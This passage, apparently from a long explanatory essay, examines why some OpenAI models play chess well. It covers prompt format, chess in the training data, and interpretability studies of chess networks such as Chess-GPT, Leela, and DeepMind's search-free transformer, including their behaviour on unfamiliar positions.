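A prompt doesn't alter a model's weights, and three sample moves are too few to teach chess. GPT-4o must therefore have already had most of the skill, which the original prompt failed to bring out. Repeating the game adds no information either, since every move is already in the prompt, but it puts an unbroken game record in the model's own reply just before the new move, as there would be for a completion model. Willison describes the repetition as a way to help the model reconstruct the state of the board. The extra tokens also allow more computation before the model chooses a move. GPT-4o's improvement doesn't show how much each of these effects contributed.

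The result seriously weakens the accusation, which was appealing largely because OpenAI was thought to have left chess out of its later models. GPT-4o was a later model and could play. The engine theory would now require GPT-4o to have a hidden engine too, one that started working only when the model copied out the game first. The adapter was supposed to switch on when it recognised chess notation, but Dynomight's original prompts already used that notation, so it should have been on from the beginning.

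Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on chosen examples, though Willison found the prompting results more convincing. A reader of the first post had connected fine-tuning to the original mystery. An OpenAI employee had worked publicly on fine-tuning a model for chess, and the reader supposed that the company had then added the data to its training set. Dynomight instead took the employee's tweet to mean that about 100 examples had raised the chat version of GPT-3.5 to the level of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Karvonen's small chess network, by comparison, had learned from 5 million games. If 100 examples are enough, the model must already have the skill, and the examples must be giving access to it.

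### One block of text or many turns

An earlier study suggests that the effect of format is not only a matter of choosing a good prompt. In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), researchers in an AI safety training programme tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model, on about 6,000 human games from Lichess, 500 games between versions of Stockfish and 300 games by GPT-3.5 models. They stopped each game at a random point and asked the model for the next move.

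Some prompts gave the model the game so far as a single block of text. Others presented the same chess content as a conversation, with one player's moves as the user's messages and the other's as the model's replies. Even before any fine-tuning, the illegal-move rate ranged from about 5% with the best prompt to just over 25% with the worst, counting only prompts that almost always produced something in the form of a chess move. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, prompted with a game record and a championship heading, had an illegal-move rate of about 0.1% as White and 0.25% as Black.

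The researchers also measured regret, which is essentially centipawn loss. With the best prompts, the chat model's average regret was surprisingly low, too close to that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct for the researchers to tell the two apart with confidence. Its legal moves were apparently about as good, and its obvious weakness was how often it failed to produce one. But regret can be measured only for legal moves, and the researchers compared models only in positions where none of them had moved illegally. This tended to remove the positions where the models were most likely to go wrong and left many where they all played almost perfectly.

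Small changes in wording had surprising effects. Telling the model to play at a rating of 2000 made very little difference, but repeating the task at the end of the message made its performance much better. Adding sample outputs made it much worse. Examples had helped in Dynomight's tests, but those were complete inputs with their answers, whereas the researchers only listed three isolated moves to illustrate the notation. One of the three was "aRxd3#", which isn't correct notation (a rook on the a-file capturing on d3 with checkmate would be "Raxd3#").

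The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt using best-of-N, a method that samples several answers and trains on the best. This removed most of the differences caused by wording, but not the difference between presenting the game as one block and splitting it across many turns. The fine-tuned models fell into two clear groups by illegal-move rate, with much lower rates for the models that read the game as one block. Regret showed the same pattern but separated the groups less clearly.

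The researchers also checked how often each pair of models chose the same move. The five models fine-tuned on single blocks agreed with one another more often than the models in any other group did. Those fine-tuned on split games agreed with these five less often than the untuned model did when it read the game as one block. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* interprets this as a failure to activate the same chess behaviour. A person who knows chess would get used to moves on separate lines in a minute or two, but GPT-3.5-turbo's skill seems to have been tied to the form of text in which it had learned the game.

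Readers fairly objected that the study didn't give the number of training examples or sampled answers, and that it was unclear whether the researchers had repeated the training to check for chance variation. They also pointed out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have changed the model only lightly, perhaps with a small LoRA adapter, in which case more training might have closed the gap. One reader thought the original title claimed too much and proposed the narrower one the study has now.

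The comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct has another weakness. No fine-tuned chat model matched its record of legal moves, and the researchers attributed this to either the chat format or the chat training. But the prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a heading that gave the names and ratings of two grandmasters and listed the model's side as the winner, while the chat model's prompt had no heading. This could explain some of the difference. The comparison between single blocks and split games doesn't have this problem, because neither kind of prompt had a heading.

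### What the training data contained

Format can explain why some OpenAI models played better than others, but not why the open models were so weak. In November 2024, Willison wrote that no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess. He favoured training data as the explanation. OpenAI had disclosed almost a year earlier, in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher.

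The appendix places these games in the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text before it is trained for conversation. The disclosure therefore shows that GPT-4 learned from selected chess games as part of its ordinary training. It doesn't give the number of games or their share of the data, and it doesn't mention GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

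The disclosure that GPT-4 was trained on chess games also shows that such data isn't enough to make a model play well on request, since GPT-4 played badly as a chat model in Acher's experiments. If the disclosure had concerned only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, people might have taken the training data as a complete explanation of why that model played well.

The claim that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on selected games is an inference. OpenAI released the model six months after GPT-4, and it played as if it had trained on a great many game records. Its rating of about 1750 is close to the threshold of 1800, but this is weak evidence because the threshold is a minimum, not an average, and the two numbers may come from different rating pools. In a comment on Dynomight's first post, a reader recalled hearing that the model had trained on millions of chess games, but the closest anyone came to providing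 a source was OpenAI's statement about GPT-4.

There is more direct evidence from two other OpenAI models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, neither of which is the text-davinci-003 that Acher tested. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* describes an experiment in which both models generated text from only the marker that separates one document from the next. A model that has learned to predict its training documents should then produce each kind of document roughly as often as it appeared in training. About 4% of davinci-002's outputs were chess games, as were about 1% of babbage-002's.

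Four per cent of documents doesn't mean 4% of the text, because a game record is short. If *d* is the share of documents that are chess games, and other documents are *k* times as long on average, the share of tokens is

*d* / (*d* + *k*(1 − *d*))

With *d* = 4% and an assumed *k* of 4, this is about 1%, which would still be a remarkable amount of chess for a general model. The models may also have had a later round of training with more chess in it. If so, an estimate based on their outputs would be too high for the original data.

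Davinci-002 also poses a problem for the theory of a switched add-on. It starts writing chess games when its input contains no chess notation, which a switch that responds to notation can't explain. At least some of its knowledge of notation must be active before any chess appears in the text. The experiment didn't test how well davinci-002 plays, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could in principle have worked differently.

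### Data and format together

Training on selected games and prompting in a suitable format explain most of what Dynomight and the others found. On this account, the open models played badly because they had been trained on too little good chess. Whether they were base or chat models made little difference, since neither kind had much skill. OpenAI's chat models had the skill but used it poorly when a game was presented as a conversation. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from similar data, but its users gave it plain text to continue.

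In crescit_eundo's thread, one user rejected the data half of this account, arguing that if it were right, training a large Llama model on many chess games would produce a good player, and that this hadn't happened. Another user asked for the results of such an experiment, but nobody gave any in the part of the discussion that followed. Karvonen had already shown that even a small language model can learn to play from game records alone, so an unusual network design isn't needed as an explanation either. Competition between kinds of data is still a possible explanation. It may partly overlap with a shortage of chess data, because a model trained on few games among billions of other documents gains little by getting better at predicting the games.

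The weakest point in the training-data explanation is still the missing information about how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained. Nobody outside OpenAI could compare it with an otherwise identical model that had seen no chess, and an adapter trained on the same games could have produced similar moves. But an adapter would also need those games, and if a model already has them in its ordinary training data, assuming an adapter adds little to the explanation.

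## What chess training builds inside a network

Outsiders can judge GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct only by its replies, because OpenAI keeps its weights private. Researchers who have a network's weights can look for a learned engine directly. They can run the network on their own computer, which rules out an external engine. They can also record the numbers it computes before it outputs a move, and change some of them to see whether the move changes. Most of this work has used chess-only networks, which are small and have well-documented training data.

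### Probes and interventions

A network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the network's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from them, such as which piece stands on e4. The usual choice is a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums. If *A* is the activity after some layer and *W* is the probe's table of weights, then

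probabilities for what is on the square = softmax(*A* · *W*)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. No weighted sum of the characters in a game record gives the position of the pieces, so a linear probe that finds them must be relying on work the network has already done.

However, a probe can score well just by learning that e1 usually holds a king and that e5 is often empty. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and compare the two scores.

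Even a large difference shows only that the information is there. The network might compute it and never use it to choose a move. To test whether the network uses it, researchers run an intervention, in which they change the network's activity while it is running, leave the input alone, and check whether the output changes as expected.

### The board inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen applied all three steps to Chess-GPT, a small network trained only on chess. It had two main versions, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both were trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, reading PGN one character at a time, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The larger version made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen rates at about 1300 Elo. The smaller one scored 46%. In a sample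 of 100 games, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying memorized games.

For each layer, Karvonen trained one probe per square to classify it as empty or as holding one of the six piece types in either colour. The best probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in 10,000 games that the network hadn't trained on. The same probes on an untrained copy were correct for 74.7%, which shows how accurate a probe can be just from learning what is usually on each square. The difference is wider for individual pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed pieces and false detections, the probes scored 0.998 for the player's own bishops in the trained network and 0.475 in the untrained one.

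High accuracy per square can still hide many errors over whole positions. A board has 64 squares, so an error rate of 0.4% means about 0.26 wrong squares per position. If the errors were independent, the probes would get the entire board right in

0.996^64 ≈ 77%

of positions. The smaller network's probes were right about 99.1% of squares, which by the same calculation gives only 56%. Errors probably aren't independent, since a misplaced piece usually makes two squares wrong at once, and if they cluster like this, more of the boards will be perfect. But the per-square figure alone can't show that the network has the whole position right. The legal-move rate is some reassurance. A network whose internal board was wrong in a quarter of positions could make 99.8% legal moves only if the errors rarely affected the piece it was moving, so some of them are probably the probe's misreadings.

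The intervention makes the case much stronger. Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activity. In symbols, the activity *x* became

*x*′ = *x* + *αp*

where *p* is the direction and *α* sets the size and sign of the change. The game record still contained the pawn. If the network chooses moves from its internal board, its new moves should be legal on a board without that pawn. Over 5,000 positions, with five sampled moves in each, 92.0% were, compared with 40.5% when Karvonen left the activity alone. The edit was not clean, since it also made the other pawns less distinct.

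Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar got a similar result in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), using a 12-layer network that they trained on Lichess games. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, measured by how much probability the network then gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break the network's activity into many features with only a few active at once, succeeded only 41% of the time. How a network works out the board from the moves is less clear, though Mei has proposed an algorithm in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

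### An estimate of the players' skill

Knowing how good players are helps predict their moves, so Karvonen trained another probe to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The board probes did best about three quarters of the way through the network, while the skill probe did best at the last layer. Karvonen guesses that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it outputs.

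Karvonen also averaged the activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference as a direction for "skill". Subtracting this direction from the activity cut the larger network's score against Stockfish's lowest level from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3%. The training games had an average rating of 1690, above the network's own level, so there may have been little room to improve by imitating better players. Adding the direction helped far more in games with random openings, perhaps because the network treated those openings as weak play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players. This is direct evidence, though from a different network, for one explanation of why GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse after Carlini's absurd game histories.

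A statistical analysis by Davis and colleagues suggested that their network's activity depended on the position and not on the moves that had led to it. This does not fit easily with an estimate of skill, which has to depend on the moves. Perhaps the estimate takes up only a small part of the activity, or perhaps the activity is the same only when a position is reached by fairly ordinary sequences of moves.

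### How far the internal board can be trusted

Ordinary games are an easy test of whether a network has learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a much harder one in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if its chosen continuation is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and they tried to refute soundness with opponents that always play legally but try to provoke an illegal reply. The most direct opponent uses the model's own probabilities to pick the move that makes an illegal reply most likely.

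Researchers trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods, and none was sound. One network, trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent that played at random and in 97% against the direct attacker. A network trained the same way on 16 million human games from Lichess made an illegal move in only 11% of games against the random opponent.

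Another of Balogh and Jelasity's opponents chose moves to make a board probe as wrong as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this attack should have been very effective. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54% of games, less often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of their networks, the board that the probe reads played no causal role in predicting the next token.

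This result doesn't overturn Karvonen's interventions, because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. In Karvonen's smaller network, editing one of the middle layers made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, while editing the last layer made 42.5% legal, hardly more than the 41% without any edit. By the last layer, the network has presumably stopped using the board and chosen a move, even though a probe can still read the board there. The new study does show that a network can have an accurate internal board in ordinary games and still break the rules when someone looks for its weak points, which no conventional engine would do.

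### Look-ahead in a single pass

An engine needs to calculate as well as keep track of the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for calculation in a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network normally supplies candidate moves to a search program. When they removed the search and had the network choose each move in one pass, it still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Google DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer has a similar design.

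Leela's network receives the position itself, with each of the 64 squares as a token, so unlike a language model that reads game records, it doesn't have to reconstruct the board. This design makes the network easier to study, because the activity at the h4 token, for example, contains information about moves to h4.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that the main network failed to solve. About 22,500 remained. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. A player who sees why the knight sacrifice works must already have h4 in mind before any piece moves there.

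They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a copy with a small change, such as an added or missing piece, that greatly affected the main network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered copy. If this lowered the probability of the right move, that square had held information the network needed.

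The log odds of a move with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues next looked for how information about the third move reaches the first. Transformers, the type of network used here and in language models, pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the one from the third move's square to the first's lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Cutting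 the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the movement of knights, bishops or rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this experiment. The network apparently relies on information about what the rook will do once it reaches h4.

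Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy. The same accuracy shouldn't be expected in ordinary positions, because every puzzle has one clear best line, which the network finds. Filtering the puzzles also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, usually as a capture, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The results were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere.

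### Why this is not an engine's search

A conventional engine plays out explicit lines of moves and searches deeper when it has more time. Leela's network, on its own, runs the same 15 layers of calculation whether the position is a mate in one or a quiet endgame. Jenner and colleagues found information about a future move in the network, and a route by which it affects the present one, but they did not find a list of positions or a rule for comparing them. They examined only one line of play per puzzle and left open whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

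Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which two different first moves were about equally good. Disturbing the network's activity at the square of the third move in one line often made it more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Later moves in both lines therefore affect the choice, which is a modest form of comparison. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh was weak.

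The network looks least like an engine in how it handles the opponent's moves. In minimax, a move's value depends on the opponent's best reply. Cruz found no set of puzzles in which patching a separate square for the second or fourth move, both played by the opponent, had a large direct effect, although probes could read some information about those moves. The mechanism also depended strongly on the geometry of the line. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square just used and the player then moved elsewhere, and it mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz concluded that the experiments couldn't settle whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not be sharp, since the same pattern worked at the first, third and fifth moves, as if the network were reusing a small routine.

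*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how a newer Leela network builds up its preference for each move. The researchers broke the network's layers into sparse features and removed them one at a time to see which moves lost probability. The hundred most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7%, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel.

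In one position, White can checkmate in one by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, a move that an engine searching just one half-move would find. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues found features that pass information about the supporting bishop's control to the h7 square, and others that register where Black's rook defends. When they made h7 look defended, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, as it should, so the mistake came from elsewhere. When they removed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the mate, the probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

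Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, recorded the move that Jenner's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. Playing strength rose from about 350 Elo at the input to 1082 after layer 10 and 2268 at the end. Along the way, the type of move often changed, for example from a greedy capture to a check and then to the right sacrifice. But in many puzzles, the network had the right move at a middle layer and a wrong one at the final layer.

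Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles, repeated Jenner's tests on them, and still found look-ahead. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the same attention connection still made the network less likely to choose the correct move. The late layers had shifted the choice towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. These results confirm that the look-ahead exists but show that it does not by itself decide the move. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot find the right one.

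The evidence for an internal board and the evidence for look-ahead come from different kinds of network. Chess-GPT learned to represent the board from text, but Karvonen didn't test it for look-ahead. Leela's network looks ahead, but it receives the board as input and trained on the results of a search program's calculations. Jenner and colleagues say their findings allow no immediate conclusions about large language models.

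Labels for parts of a network also need care. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that some features in the chess network Maia-3 respond to forks and pins, often on the squares involved. The blog series *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* begins with evidence that a network recognises knight forks at one attention layer, but its author says later results complicate the idea of a single "knight fork" head.

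### What would show a separate chess mechanism in a general model

Testing whether chess is separate from a network's other abilities requires a general model, because a chess-only network has no other abilities. Neuroscience has a suitable test, called a double dissociation. If an injury destroys one patient's speech but spares arithmetic, the reason might simply be that arithmetic is easier. If another patient loses arithmetic but keeps speech, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain.

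For a language model, let *C* be the components that matter most for chess and *R* those that matter most for comparable reasoning tasks. Let *D*(*X*, task) be the drop in accuracy after someone disables *X*. A separable chess mechanism requires all of the following:

*D*(*C*, chess) is large, and *D*(*C*, other tasks) is small

*D*(*R*, other tasks) is large, and *D*(*R*, chess) is small

The other tasks must make similar demands to chess, requiring the model to track a changing state through a long text and answer in a strict format. Following a game of draughts or working out what a short program prints would be good choices. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components should have little effect on chess or the other tasks. The chess score should cover legal moves and general play as well as puzzles, since the forgotten puzzles show that interfering with a network can sometimes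 improve its puzzle score.

If disabling *C* ruined only the model's chess, and disabling *R* also ruined its chess, the model would be combining special chess knowledge with general reasoning, as one would expect of a model that works out its moves in writing.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have run this kind of test on other abilities. They used six general models with downloadable weights and between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For every task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer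 to that neuron:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity

The researchers then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with the values from the alternative problem, and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. Replacing the activity of neurons for formal reasoning reduced accuracy by 32.0% on other formal tasks and by 3.0% on tasks from other domains.

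None of the 46 tasks was chess, and nobody appears to have published the double test for chess in a general model. The method would transfer fairly easily to single moves, because a researcher can shift one piece to make a different move best, much as Jenner and colleagues did. It would be harder to apply to a model that writes thousands of words before moving. It would be interesting to learn whether the chess neurons overlap with those for logic and code or form their own group.

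Even a clear double dissociation would show only that the chess mechanism is narrow, not that a developer had installed it. In the models that Han and colleagues studied, arithmetic and social reasoning separated during ordinary training, although nobody had built separate parts for them. It would be more informative to find that every way of disabling chess also damaged comparable tasks, because a separate chess network would then be an unlikely explanation.

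Other studies suggest the result might not be clear. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the mechanisms for grammar-like tasks with those for tasks such as reasoning. It found a separation when it tested how well the components for one task could perform another, but not on its other measures of similarity. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled parts of models to imitate the effects of brain injury. It isolated circuits for some language functions, but found the resulting impairments highly entangled. As the title of *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) suggests, a probe may find a subject in a model that has no removable set of neurons for it. That study attributes the difference to the granularity of the training data. The 2026 system that joins a Leela network to a language model would be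 a useful check on the method because it contains a chess component by design, which the test ought to find.

Outsiders can't run any of this on a closed model. They would need to read and change its activity at every layer, and finding the important neurons efficiently would also require sensitivities calculated from the weights. A commercial service normally returns only text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. *ChessQA* (2025), a chess benchmark covering 15 models from seven families, therefore treats them all as black boxes that take in text and produce text. OpenAI could run the double test on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct if it still has the weights. Everyone else has to change the input instead, for example by choosing positions that ordinary games would never reach.

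## A chess-only transformer tested on unfamiliar positions and rules

Tests of a suspected chess specialist are hard to interpret without knowing how a real one behaves. In 2024, Google DeepMind described a network trained only on chess. In 2025, other researchers trained a closely related network and tested it on positions that rarely or never occur in ordinary games. These networks are specialists by design, so their results show which tests a specialist can pass.

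### Compressing a search into a network

DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) first appeared under the title "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced about 15 billion labelled moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

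Each label is a win percentage that Stockfish reached by searching many lines of play, but the network gets only the result. Its input is a position in FEN and one candidate move, and training adjusts its 270 million parameters until its output is close to Stockfish's number. The output consists of probabilities for 128 narrow ranges of win percentage, and their average is the value of the move:

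value(move) = sum over ranges of P(range | position, move) × win percentage of the range

To choose a move, the software runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value. It never plays out any replies. Stockfish did all the compute-intensive searching beforehand, when it labelled the data.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't be looking up stored answers. It must compute something from the board that approximates the result of a search. The number of layers seems to matter. Among smaller networks of equal size, those with at least 8 layers solved about 80% of puzzles, compared with 40% to 55% for those with 2 or 4 layers. This fits the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in a Leela network. The approximation isn't perfect, since Stockfish solved 99.8% with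 the settings that produced the labels.

The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in 174 games against humans, but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings are poorly calibrated against each other, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reached 1755 against programs, close to Acher's estimate of 1750 from a different set of opponents.

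The DeepMind network plays strong chess but is very poor at telling legal moves from illegal ones. Stockfish's labels cover only legal moves, so training never corrected the network's outputs for illegal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose from all 1,968 possible move codes, it picked a legal move on none of the opening boards they tried and on 10.5% of the puzzle boards. A version trained to predict Stockfish's best move directly picked a legal move at least 99.5% of the time. A network that usually picks illegal moves when unrestricted can therefore still play excellent chess if other software supplies the legal moves.

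The system that played on Lichess also used an external engine, Stockfish, to choose some moves. In clearly won positions, many moves had values near 100%, and the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. If its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the software played the one Stockfish rated highest. Ruoss and colleagues disclosed this step, which affected only positions that were already winning.

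Other networks now play stronger chess. Leela Chess Zero's developers compared their networks with this one in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). In a tournament held by Ruoss and colleagues, a Leela network without search finished 119 points ahead of theirs. *Chessformer* has since reported advances in playing strength, predicting human moves and interpretability, all with one transformer design.

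### A board with three knights

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár examined how far such a network learns the rules of chess. They trained a network of the same design and size on DeepMind's positions, but had it predict Stockfish's best move directly, without a list of legal moves to choose from. Before training, they removed every board on which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Removing these boards, which arise only through pawn promotion and made up 0.43% of the data, left about 525 million.

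An invented position shows what this makes it possible to test:

`4r1k1/8/8/1N6/6N1/4N3/8/4K3 w - - 0 60`

White has a king on e1 and knights on b5, e3 and g4. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8. The knight on e3 can't move, because it shields the white king from the rook. The knight on g4 can jump to f6, where it gives check and attacks the rook.

No board in the training data had three white knights. But a network that has learned how knights move and how pins work, and can combine these rules freely, should handle three knights as well as it handles two. The ability to deal with new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization.

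Rule extrapolation is a kind of compositional generalization that Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) defined in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* using strings of letters. They trained networks on strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and every a comes before every b. They then gave the networks a beginning such as "bbaab", which breaks the second rule, and checked whether the networks would still follow the first, for instance by adding one "a". Transformers did well on this language but struggled with a simpler one that required an even number of a's.

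The chess position breaks the regularity that White never has three knights. The network shows rule extrapolation if it still chooses a legal move. Mészáros and colleagues separately measure strategy adaptation, which here requires finding the knight jump to f6 rather than a pointless legal move.

### Legal moves and good moves

The researchers tested the network on two sets of ordinary boards and six sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the unfamiliar sets came from real games and puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops. The fourth had the 959 Chess960 starting positions that differ from the normal one. Chess960 shuffles the back-rank pieces but keeps the king between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours. The fifth set used shuffles that ignore these two conditions. For the sixth, the researchers built boards with 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights against a lone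 black king.

| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
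| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

A random choice from the 1,968 move codes would be legal about 1.5% of the time in a position with 30 legal moves, so the network's legal-move rates are far above chance. It made four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece. Since 342 of these puzzles had a pinned piece on the board, it usually handled pins correctly.

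The transformer also solved unfamiliar puzzles nearly as well as ordinary ones, finding the whole solution in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions on average, which may have helped a little.

The network agreed with Stockfish much less often on the other unfamiliar boards, partly because of how agreement was measured. A puzzle normally has one right move, but a player with an extra queen may have several good moves that Stockfish rates almost equally. The network failed more clearly on the boards with many knights and rooks, where its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. If such a board has 60 legal moves, a random move would be among the ten best about 17% of the time.

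### Chess960 against engines and on Lichess

Full games are a harder test, because the network has to keep finding good moves. The researchers had it play 500 games of ordinary chess and 500 of Chess960 against Stockfish's five lowest levels. It scored 61% in ordinary chess, ranking between levels 2 and 3, and 36% in Chess960, ranking between levels 0 and 1. Its rating relative to these opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960 than in ordinary chess.

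Missing opening knowledge can't fully explain this drop. The ordinary games began from standard openings, and in the Chess960 games a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides. The network still played worse after it took over. Its moves were legal 99.36% of the time in Chess960, compared with 99.92% in ordinary chess. Over 40 moves, these rates imply a 23% chance of at least one illegal move in Chess960 and 3% in ordinary chess.

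Stockfish does not have this problem because it searches the same way from any starting position. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports that adding search also makes language models significantly stronger at board games, including Chess960.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network had a rating of 1550 in bullet, a very fast form of ordinary chess, and 1571 in Chess960. It was rated above 48.5% of bullet players and 42.9% of Chess960 players. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so an unfamiliar starting position weakens them too.

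This is plausible, but the ratings are poor evidence for it. The network played humans in only 14% of the bullet games and 57% of the Chess960 games. Its Chess960 opponents had an average rating of 2041, and it scored 30% against them. If every opponent had been rated 2041, that score would imply an Elo rating of about 1890, more than 300 points above the network's actual rating, so the opponents' ratings probably varied widely. Each of the network's ratings is also based on only 100 games.

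The network was much weaker than DeepMind's even in ordinary chess. Its blitz rating, earned mostly against programs, was 1493, while DeepMind's had reached 2299 against programs. One likely reason is that it learned only the move Stockfish ranked best in each position, without values for the alternatives. Ruoss and colleagues found that small networks trained on the same games were rated 492 points higher when they learned the values of all moves. The network also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, and it drew 41% of its bullet games.

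### Learned rules or learned habits

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned more of the structure of chess than statistical pattern matching would explain. Their best evidence comes from the unfamiliar puzzles, where 99.6% of its moves were legal and its solution rate fell only slightly. They also cite the order in which it learned: first to move only its own pieces, then to choose legal moves on ordinary boards, and soon afterwards to do so on unfamiliar ones. If it had memorized each kind of board separately, it would not be expected to improve on boards missing from its training data.

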